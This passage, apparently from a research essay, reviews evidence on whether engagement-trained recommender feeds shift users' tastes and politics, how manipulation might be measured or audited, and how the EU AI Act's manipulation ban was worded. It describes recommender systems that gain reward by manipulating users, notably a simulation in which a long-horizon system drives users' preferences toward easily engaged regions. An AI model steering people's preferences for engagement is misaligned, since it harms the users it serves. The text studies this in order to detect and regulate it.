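Most public evidence on deployed feeds comes from papers by the companies' own engineers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls a system that YouTube researchers described in 2019 the cleanest public case of a formal result from reinforcement learning in an already sophisticated product. The system's main measure of success was the time users spent watching videos, but the learned policy controlled only part of the recommender.

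Most recommender systems still seem to rank items by users' immediate reactions. *LIGE-GR* (Srinivas, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes today's leading products as generally scoring each item separately. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from Pinterest, reports that reinforcement learning was still rare in the largest online recommender systems. The obstacles are the enormous number of items to choose from and the cost of rebuilding working software.

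Meta has begun to optimize recommendations over a slightly longer horizon. Its new system chooses about ten videos together, accounting for how each affects the user's response to later ones. In week-long A/B tests, the basic version raised time spent by 1.14% on Instagram Reels and 0.72% on Facebook Video. A more elaborate version, which weighs each video by the chance that the user will still be watching when it comes up and estimates the value of the places not yet filled, raised time spent on Reels by a further 0.69%. That estimate stops at the end of the list, so the system has little to gain from slowly changing a user's tastes. Srinivas and colleagues found that the longer horizon did not narrow the feed, since the basic version's lists covered more topics and contained 6.23% less material from creators the user already knew.

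Ben Ayed and colleagues extended the horizon to a whole session. They modeled recommendation as a Markov decision process with a discounted reward and trained the policy on a simulator built from an existing ranking model. In an A/B test on a video platform, the policy increased the number of videos watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81% compared with one-step ranking. The simulated session ends when the user leaves, and the description of her general interests stays fixed throughout. The system can therefore learn that one video makes her more receptive to the next, but it can't learn to exploit lasting changes in her preferences because the simulator doesn't include any.

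Another Pinterest team optimized recommendations over a longer period without reinforcement learning. In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) changed the ranking score for one part of Pinterest to include the predicted chance that a user would save an item and return to it, in most cases within a week. In a two-month test with 24 million users, this increased the number of active users by 0.1%. The team considered reinforcement learning over several days highly challenging, partly because it is hard to tell which of thousands of recommendations brought someone back.

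Pinterest went further with *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), which defines the ideal objective as a discounted sum of the user's future returns, the same form as J above. Because returns are rare and hard to trace to a particular recommendation, Pinterest trains on behaviour that tends to precede them, such as what a user saves or downloads after opening an item. It uses the framework on its home feed, search, related items and notifications. In one home-feed test, rewarding items that led to later downloads and screenshots raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36% and weekly active users by 0.1%.

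This system shows a limit to Russell's concession about supervised learning. A model trained by supervised learning to predict what a user will do for the rest of the session can still favour items that make her keener. It can also favour items that keen users happen to open, because it learns what comes before engagement, which may not be what causes it.

One of Pinterest's rewards directly targets people's interests. Wang and colleagues doubled the weight of training examples in which users engaged with something unlike their established interests. The share of weekly users who used Pinterest in two or more ways rose by 0.18%. The company is deliberately rewarding its feed for widening what people do on the service, rather than for making them narrow and predictable. Some of these users may have acquired a new taste, while others may only have discovered that Pinterest catered to one they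 already had.

The same team also encountered the problem of averages when it penalised items that people opened and abandoned within a second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed engagement and retention falling among less active users. The team then set a separate threshold for them, and the trends turned positive for both groups.

The system with the longest horizon in these papers is at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes how it uses reinforcement learning to value a recommendation by what it adds to the long-term relationship between a viewer and a creator. Kuaishou ran the system for a fifth of its short-video feed's users in November and December 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. This training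 could reward a feed for making a viewer fonder of a creator, as Russell's third step requires. It could also reward the feed for introducing her to creators she would have liked anyway, and watch time and retention would rise in both cases.

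## What experiments on real platforms show

Because platforms' A/B tests record only behaviour, academic researchers have changed people's feeds and then surveyed them. Most of the surveys were about politics, so researchers know much more about how feeds affect political attitudes than about how they affect tastes in music, sport or shopping.

Many of the surveys measure affective polarisation, meaning hostility towards supporters of the other party, not disagreement over policy. People rate each side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers also report effects in standard deviations (SD), which compare a change with how widely people differ. An increase of 0.1 SD moves someone from the 50th percentile of a group to about the 54th.

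### Turning the ranked feed off

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, worked with Meta to test the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram. For three months around the 2020 US election, they randomly assigned consenting users either to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, or to a control group that kept the normal ranking.

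People spent much less time on both platforms without the ranking, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil or hateful content. Their polarisation did not change significantly, either on the issues or in their feelings about the other party.

In a companion experiment, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed 23,377 Facebook users about a third less content from like-minded sources. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*).

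These results are hard to interpret. Removing ranking for three months would change nothing if ranking had never influenced anyone, but it might also change nothing if years of ranking had already shifted people's preferences in the lasting way that Russell's second step describes.

The control group's feed also changed during the experiment. Around the start of November 2020, Meta began making 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking so that fewer people would see untrustworthy news, according to University College Dublin's account of later research. For part of the experiment, the control group therefore had a feed with less untrustworthy news than usual.

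A chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline. One of the experts in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* objected that it does nothing to hold back people who post constantly. Users also liked its content less. In the experiment, it showed more untrustworthy posts and fewer uncivil ones, so any harm from the first change could have offset a benefit from the second.

### Turning it on

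In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could test the effects of switching in either direction without the company's help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about three quarters had been using the ranked feed before the experiment, and the rest had been using the chronological one.

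Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 0.14 SD more engaged, and their views on policy and current news became 0.12 SD more conservative. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the 3,759 people who started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or party identification.

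Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed contained somewhat more conservative posts than the chronological one, more posts from political activists, and fewer than half as many from news organisations. People who switched to the ranked feed began following conservative activists, so even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one kept following the same accounts, so they still saw much of the same material. This may also be why the Meta experiment found no effect.

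Of all these experiments, this one best supports Russell's second step, because the feed changed whom people followed, and those follows would outlast the feed. But participants took the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so the experiment didn't test whether any change in their opinions would last. The asymmetry might also arise because people who had opted out of the default feed differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

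Russell's distinction between preference updates and preference changes also matters here. A woman who follows a conservative activist may have found someone who expresses views she already held. That explanation would fit the finding that Republicans and independents accounted for most of the effect, while Democrats changed little. It fits less well with the change in people's policy priorities, unless the posts only gave them new information about inflation or crime.

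The experiment doesn't support the later steps. X's users moved to the right but didn't become more hostile or more partisan, and a conservative shift isn't evidence that training selected for predictable users. The researchers also warn that the effect may depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

### Changing which posts people see

Other researchers keep the ranked feed and move particular posts up or down. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; later version published in *Science*, 2025), using a browser extension that re-ordered the feed as it loaded. A language model flagged political posts that had at least four of eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of the average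 feed.

The experiment involved 1,256 people and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with no changes for the first three days. One treatment group then saw 91% fewer of the flagged posts than its control group, and afterwards rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer. Another saw 23% more and rated the other party 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The estimates are imprecise, and the true warming could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees. People who saw fewer of the posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

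In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and much longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, they altered what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit on desktop computers. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

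Taken together, the five alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has typically grown in two and a half years in the United States. Only the two alternatives just described had significant effects individually, of 0.042 and 0.044 SD. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and the effect on it only just passed the usual threshold for significance, so this result would be fragile on its own. It is more credible because Piccardi and colleagues found a change of similar size.

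Both experiments show that the content of a feed can change how people feel about one another. But the researchers decided which posts to move, so the experiments don't show that training a recommender for engagement would lead it to select the harmful content.

The measurements of time spent bear on Russell's third step. Under the alternatives, people spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, as one would expect when outsiders change a feed that a company has tuned to hold attention. On X, however, people spent 0.32 minutes more. X may not have been aiming for time alone, but if its training had missed a gain that outsiders could produce by re-ordering posts, it seems less likely to have found the subtler gain from changing what users want over months.

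### Recommendations on a copy of YouTube

The best-known story of a feed making people more extreme is the YouTube "rabbit hole", in which each recommendation goes a little further than the last. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in four experiments with 8,883 people, about gun control or the minimum wage. They built a site that resembled YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations.

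In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, watching for about 23 minutes on average. After each video, some saw four recommendations split evenly between the two sides of the issue. For others, three of the four recommendations agreed with the video they had just watched.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals than with balanced recommendations, and 12 points lower among conservatives. Picking at random would have produced a difference of about 12 points, so people were largely taking what the site offered. The slant also affected how long some moderates watched, adding 7.3 minutes in one case and cutting 4.9 minutes in another.

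Opinions hardly changed. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments were sensitive enough to detect small changes. Moderates who got slanted recommendations ended up with slightly different opinions depending on whether their first video was liberal or conservative.

The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole idea by giving people a fixed sequence of videos. Whether the videos became steadily more extreme made no detectable difference to people's opinions. Liu and colleagues also analysed the transcripts of the real videos and found that extreme ones led to slightly more moderate recommendations. These results count against the drift from jogging to ultramarathons that Quanta Magazine described, at least for these two political topics and for recommendations that don't use a viewer's history. YouTube may also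 have been different before it changed its algorithm in 2019.

### What ranking by engagement selects

Russell's fifth step depends partly on whether pursuing engagement brings extreme material to the top of the feed. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They then showed the user all the tweets in random order and asked about each one.

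Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47 SD), took more partisan positions (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility to the other side (0.24 SD) than tweets in the chronological feed. They also left readers feeling worse about the other side (0.17 SD). When asked which tweets they wanted to see, users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall (0.06 SD), but they preferred the chronological selection for political tweets (0.18 SD).

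That last result fits poorly with a simple version of Russell's argument. If a feed had changed people until they wanted what it showed them, they should say they want it. Twitter's users were engaging with political tweets they would rather not have seen, which looks more like the feed exploiting a weakness than like it having already changed what they want. But Milli and colleagues studied users at only one point in time, so they couldn't tell whether the same users would have objected more strongly a few years earlier.

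Re-ordering tweets by what users said they wanted made the feed less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side remained about as common as before. A company that replaced clicks with survey answers might therefore narrow the range of political views its users read.

It is also unclear why hostile posts do well. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. A feed ranked for engagement could therefore show more hostile posts just by showing more political posts of every kind. In that case extremity itself would not increase engagement, and the link between extreme users and reliable clicks would be weaker than Russell supposes.

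Experiments on X can't settle this because outsiders don't know exactly what its feed is optimising. On Bluesky, a smaller network, researchers could build the feeds themselves. They assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three feeds for about two months around the 2024 election (Northwestern Institute for Policy Research, *Detox for Social Media*). The engagement-ranked feed amplified political content and moral outrage. It also made users worse at perceiving social norms (Northwestern University, 2026). A chronological feed and one that diversified posts by how extreme they were gave people a better experience. This is fairly direct evidence that ranking by engagement can distort what people believe about others, which is a harm even if their own wants stay the same.

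Rankings and user activity can also form a feedback loop. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes interactive experiments in which hundreds of people used rankings that kept updating in response to their activity. The amplification occurred in a system the researchers had built, so it shows what such a loop can do but not how strong the loop is on any large platform.

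### Whether users become more predictable

None of the experiments described so far measured how well a model could predict its users, so they don't test Russell's fourth step. A user who becomes more conservative or less hostile might become easier or harder to predict.

The closest evidence comes from short-video apps. *Toward a recursive process model of problematic short-form video use* cites a study that followed new users of a large platform for a year. Their viewing became less varied, which would probably make their next choice easier to predict. But more accurate personalisation did not necessarily narrow their viewing, and users' own narrow preferences played an important part.

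Without a randomly chosen comparison group, the narrowing has several possible explanations. New users may sample widely at first, then settle on what they already liked. The feed may be getting better at matching their tastes without changing them. Users with varied interests may also lose patience and leave, as happened in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service.

There is less randomised evidence about feeds of this kind. In one of the studies in *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, Chinese undergraduates kept using their normal platforms but switched from personalised feeds to chronological, subscription or friend-based ones for 14 days. The researchers asked how varied the content seemed, which is a poor measure of predictability, and how far the students felt in control of their decisions. They caution that leaving a personalised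 feed can also mean leaving its autoplay and infinite scroll, so they could not isolate the effect of the algorithm.

A platform could test the fourth step much more directly with a version of the experiment that Freitas-Groff proposed. New users would get either a personalised or an unpersonalised feed for a year. They would then all see the same randomly chosen items for a week, while identical models learned to predict each group's clicks. The items in the final week have to be the same for everyone, because a feed full of boxing clips would make a boxing fan look predictable even if her tastes hadn't narrowed.

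### Why the results differ

Length of exposure is the obvious explanation for the mixture of small effects and null results, but effects don't grow steadily with it:

| Study | Platform | Time on the altered feed | Effect on feelings about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube | About 23 minutes | No consistent effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 7 days | Other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder |
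| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The type of change made to the feed seems to matter more. Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to make people hostile and got an effect within a week. Guess and colleagues changed the order of the whole feed, which made some kinds of bad content rarer and others more common.

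Earlier exposure probably matters too. Someone who has used a ranked feed for years may already have changed as much as she is going to, and she still follows the accounts it showed her. Only the experiment on X included many people who had been avoiding the ranked feed, and they were the ones whose opinions changed.

Results also depend on which outcome an experiment measures. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions about current issues shift more quickly than party identity, which may take much longer than several weeks. If so, an experiment that measures affective polarisation in the middle of an American election is unlikely to find a preference shift. A taste for boxing videos, which few people hold as a matter of principle, might change much more easily, but none of the experiments in the table measured anything like it.

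Finally, the platforms control much of what researchers can do. Guess and colleagues needed Meta's cooperation to change the feed itself, and Meta was changing its ranking for other reasons at the same time. Independent researchers don't need that cooperation, but browser extensions usually can't reach phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely largely on participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed, and X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling anyone.

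Even a perfectly run experiment of this kind would miss some effects. If creators make angrier posts because a ranked feed rewards them, people with chronological feeds see those posts too. Comparing the groups would then understate ranking's effect on society as a whole.

### What a null result can rule out

Defenders of Russell's argument can reply that a few weeks are too short to detect gradual change. Suppose a feed shifted people's attitudes by 0.01 SD a week. After seven weeks the total would be 0.07 SD, which the experiment on X could easily have missed, since its margin of error for people who switched to the ranked feed was about 0.09 SD. After a year the total would be 0.52 SD, more than four times the shift the experiment found. And if only 2% of users moved, by half a standard deviation each, the average would change by just 0.01 SD. Liu and colleagues say their results can't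 exclude slow radicalisation or effects on a few susceptible people.

If every null result can be answered by saying that the change takes longer, no experiment could ever count against the claim. Researchers also cannot simply keep enlarging their experiments. Liu and colleagues had difficulty finding enough participants, and they doubt that controlled studies will ever detect effects much smaller than the ones they looked for.

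The claim becomes testable again if its defenders say how fast the change should happen and whether it should build up. If the warming that Piccardi and colleagues found after a week had continued at the same rate, it would have reached about 55 degrees after 26 weeks. Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 degrees in their six-month experiment. The comparison is rough, because their alternative rankings were mostly milder and worked only on desktop computers, but it suggests that the effect of a changed feed soon levels off. Stray and colleagues also suspect this, because users typically take about three months to adjust to a new ranking.

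A feed could still gradually change whom people follow and what they enjoy, with little effect on how they feel about a political party. But the slower the change, the less likely it is to increase the reward within the time horizon used in training. Slow change would therefore support Russell's second step but weaken his third, because the feed would mostly be changing people as a side effect.

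## Telling manipulation from an ordinary change of taste

Proving that a feed changed someone's lasting tastes does not prove that it manipulated them. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) uses her as an example of how recommendations can help someone understand herself. A ban on manipulation has to allow experiences like hers while still prohibiting a feed that turns a casual viewer into an angry partisan.

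One simple test for manipulation is to ask users whether they are happy with how they have changed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a hypothetical user, Bob, to show how this test can fail. Bob doesn't want conspiracy theories in his feed. If the feed shows them anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants to see nothing else, and he would then say he approves of the change.

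Another test, which judges the feed by what the user wanted at the start, would also rule out good influences. A teacher whose pupil hated algebra in September and enjoys it by June would fail it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that software for choosing maths exercises would be useless if it had no influence on pupils. The test can also entrench a bad starting point. If a user was already a conspiracy theorist when he joined, a feed that served his original wishes would keep him one, and would draw him back if he began to lose interest.

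Some apparent changes of taste are only random variation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a study of how people's moral judgements vary over time, distinguishes legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones and from random variation. If someone gives different answers in March and May, the difference could be any of the three, and telling which requires knowing what caused it.

### Measuring the distance from "safe shifts"

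In the 2022 paper that Russell co-wrote, Carroll and colleagues name a few kinds of preference change that they are willing to trust, which they call "safe shifts". They flag any recommender system that would take users far from these shifts, which lets them avoid defining a bad change.

The check begins by forecasting what a user would want after many rounds with a recommender system she has never used. The researchers train a neural network on logs of the items each user saw and the ones she picked. The network estimates her current preferences from her history, and a fixed formula, the choice model, turns this estimate into the probability that she will pick each item on the next list. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit her real picks. To test a new recommender system, the researchers use it to generate a list, simulate the user's pick with the trained network and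 choice model, add that pick to her history and repeat.

They then compare the forecast with a safe shift. An item's value to a user is x · u, where x describes the item and u her preferences. The distance is

D = the sum, over all rounds, of (x · u under the new feed) − (x · u under the safe shift)

where x is always the item she picks under the new feed. D is large if she enjoys things that would not have appealed to her had her preferences followed the safe course.

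Carroll and colleagues use two safe shifts. In one, a user's preferences stay the same as at the start. In the other, they change as they would if the user saw randomly chosen items, which stands in for having no recommender system.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each user's preferences were a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users gradually moved towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices less random around 80 and 270 degrees, so a feed could gain engagement by moving users there. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's fourth step and can't count as evidence for it.

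The table gives the average value of what users picked over ten rounds, judged by three sets of preferences. The penalised systems were trained to do well on all three.

| Recommender system | Users' current preferences (engagement) | Starting preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next step only, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
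| Long horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon system got the most engagement by moving users into one small region of the circle, where they picked things they would previously have found worthless. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company might disagree, given that Meta increased time spent on Reels by only 1.14% when it lengthened its system's horizon.

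These scores rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which a company would have to estimate. When the researchers instead trained both long-horizon systems on the learned model, the model's estimated combined scores were 15.15 for the penalised system and 7.17 for the ordinary one. The true scores were 15.52 and 3.36. The model ranked the two systems correctly, but its estimate for the ordinary one was more than twice the true score, so a regulator who relied on the estimates and set the pass mark at 5 would have approved a system that should have failed.

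Real users would be harder to model than simulated ones. The method needs a good model of how people choose, and it treats preferences as whatever drives a person's choices at the moment, so it could miss their longer-term aims. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to change users' preferences, which may not happen on every platform.

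### Choosing a baseline

Comparing a feed with either safe shift can give the wrong result. The pupil's new enjoyment of algebra would count as a departure from starting preferences, and serving those preferences can still make someone miserable. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

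The random feed allows for some change, but it is only one idea of what "no recommender system" means. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also mention a chronological feed, a competitor's feed and no platform at all. An auditor's conclusion can depend on which comparison she chooses and what she measures. If she used the chronological feed from Meta's 2020 experiment, she could find Facebook's ranked feed better or worse depending on whether she counted untrustworthy posts or uncivil ones. A change that would have happened anyway can also be harmful, as when someone becomes an extremist without any help from an algorithm.

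Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system that can change its user, and find each one flawed. Some reward unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. One of the cautious standards accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the user might come to have. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this standard is doing nothing.

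They also observe that the same numbers could look harmless if the conspiracy theories were replaced with classical music that Bob dislikes until he knows it well. The numbers would then describe an education. No formula based only on how much Bob changes and how satisfied he is before and after can distinguish the two cases.

### What people want to want

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys something but wishes she didn't. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that only meta-preferences can separate welcome shifts in preference from unwelcome ones. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. If a feed gave him a taste for mushroom dishes, he would welcome the change, even though his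 new preferences would differ from those he started with and probably from those a random feed would have produced.

People also care about how their preferences change. Someone might be happy to become interested in politics by reading about it, but object if a feed got her interested by repeatedly provoking her. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender system should ask for consent before showing material likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers. This assumes that the system can predict the change. They admit that a system could evade the safeguard by changing the user's meta-preferences first. They expect meta-preferences to be harder to change than ordinary preferences, because a nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, but they leave open how much harder.

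Clicks and watch time reveal little about meta-preferences. Brown describes a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may want more videos like it, or the opening may have caught his eye even though he thinks such videos are a waste of time. He may hate what he is watching, or his spouse may have started talking to him. The log records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown concludes that a better system would almost certainly have to ask people what they want to see.

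Kanwal and Tran (2026) say in *Constructive Alignment* that asking people about their preferences can influence the answers. They cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, though the odds are identical. They would use meta-preferences to limit what a system may do to a person, rather than as another goal to maximise. One limit concerns how much conflict the system may create between her immediate wants and her deeper values. Another concerns how far she would reject, looking back, the process by which it changed her. The second limit alone would allow Bob's feed, since the converted Bob has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit how much the system influences a person, which again requires a baseline.

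### Impulsive and considered preferences

A feed can also work against a user without changing her tastes. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. If a clip appeals to the impulsive self, she moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe the situation:

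- v is the average value of a clip to the considered self while she is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each clip, that the considered self wants to continue.
- p is the chance that a clip hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

If she opens the app, then on average

clips watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

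net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − pW ÷ (1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the clips she wanted, and the second covers those she watched after she had had enough. Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. She watches five clips and gains 5. If better clips raise q to about 0.89, she watches nine and gains 9. If the platform instead makes the clips more moreish, raising p to 0.8, she also watches nine but gains only 1. The platform sees nine clips in both cases. If p reaches 0.9, her net benefit falls to −4 and she stops opening the app. As p rises, engagement would therefore climb steadily and then collapse.

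This happens even to a platform that wants to make users happy, if it treats what they watch as proof of what they want. It also fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking favoured political tweets that users said they would rather not see. But the model assumes that the considered self's preferences are the ones that count. Its user's tastes also never change, so a ban that covered only preference shifts would not protect her.

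Detecting the problem requires evidence other than engagement data. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that when young adults arranged a news feed themselves, it resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than a random ordering did. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that steers YouTube Shorts towards what people say they want. Fifteen people used it for ten days in two groups. One group had to remember to update their wishes and apply them. The other got short prompts while scrolling, and the extension adjusted their feed automatically. In the second group, 49.3% of the videos were ones people wanted to see, compared with 20.3% in the first. People in the second group also revised their stated wishes an average of 11.5 times, while those in the first hardly ever did. The experiment was very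 small, and the prompts may have shaped people's wishes as well as recorded them.

### Four axes and an outside auditor

Because no agreed definition of manipulation exists, Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe it along four axes:

- **Incentive:** influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning its influence, rather than having it by accident. This implies nothing about consciousness.
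- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- **Harm:** people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

In a hypothetical case, a woman joins a video platform to watch local news. Over six months, the share of angry political clips in her feed rises from 5% to 30%, and she starts looking for them elsewhere. An outside auditor suspects manipulation.

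Drift in the feed is the easiest part to measure, because an auditor can create fake accounts with scripted tastes. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 such accounts for up to 16 days, using a language model to decide which videos each would watch and like. TikTok generally showed accounts more of the side they already favoured, but it steered those interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral material. On American politics, feeds drifted towards left-leaning videos, perhaps because of events at the time. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) found a drift away from politics and towards cheerful videos. So an auditor can't assume that a feed tends towards outrage. Scripted accounts also can't be used to detect a preference shift, because their tastes never change.

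To establish an incentive, the auditor would need to know what the company rewards, including which versions of the system it keeps after A/B tests. Published code shows only part of this. She would also have to separate the incentive to win clicks today from the incentive in Russell's argument, which is to make the woman a keener viewer later. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think the first incentive has plausibly contributed to the spread of angry posts, and note that companies have had to demote such posts deliberately. But the posts could also have spread because people wanted to see them.

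Intent is the hardest axis to measure from outside the company. Someone would have to retrain the system without its influence on users' later tastes, as in the test from Russell's third step, and see whether it still recommended the angry clips. Only the company, or an auditor with deep access to its systems, could do that.

An auditor can investigate whether influence is covert by surveying users, but asking people whether a feed has changed them may prompt them to say yes. It would be better to ask them what they think the feed will show next, and why. Their explanations can be badly wrong. Brown imagines a progressive Muslim in London who takes the conservative videos in her feed as a sign that she behaves like a conservative, and so distances herself from her family. The platform had shown her the videos only because of her neighbourhood.

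Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it probably does, since someone who knows about the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and objects has been coerced. Ashton and Franklin hold that a person can be manipulated even when she understands exactly how it works. Outrage supports their view, because the woman may know that the feed is making her angry and still keep watching. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses incentive, intent and covertness to interpret the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative", and treats covertness as a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation.

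Showing harm requires a long study of real people with a comparison group. It also requires a value judgement, since anger may be the right response to a corrupt local council. To rely less on her own politics, the auditor could ask new users how much political content they would like to be watching in six months. She could then compare their answers with what they watch by that time, and ask whether they approve of the change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that platforms ask similar questions. If most users had wanted no increase but were watching six times as much, while a comparison group on another feed had hardly changed, the auditor would have strong evidence that the feed had overridden their wishes. If those users now said they were glad of the change, she would have to decide which answer should count.

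## What Article 5 prohibits and how its wording changed

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its own version on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament voted for another on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in talks between 6 and 8 December 2023, according to the Council of the European Union's analysis of the final compromise text (2024). The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is dated 13 June 2024.

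### From hidden messages to manipulation

In the Commission's proposal, Article 5(1)(a) covered only subliminal techniques, which work "beyond a person's consciousness". *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2024) recounts the classic example from 1957, when a man named Vicary flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" on a cinema screen for a three-thousandth of a second every five seconds. He reported that sales of Coca-Cola rose by 18.1% and popcorn by 57.7%, but other researchers have often challenged the experiment. Zhong and colleagues knew of no concrete evidence that AI had manipulated anyone this way. A ban on hidden messages would hardly have affected recommender systems, since users can see the clips and posts in their feeds.

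The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document of 24 November, puts the competing versions side by side. All rows but the last in the table below concern Article 5(1)(a).

| | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | As Parliament |
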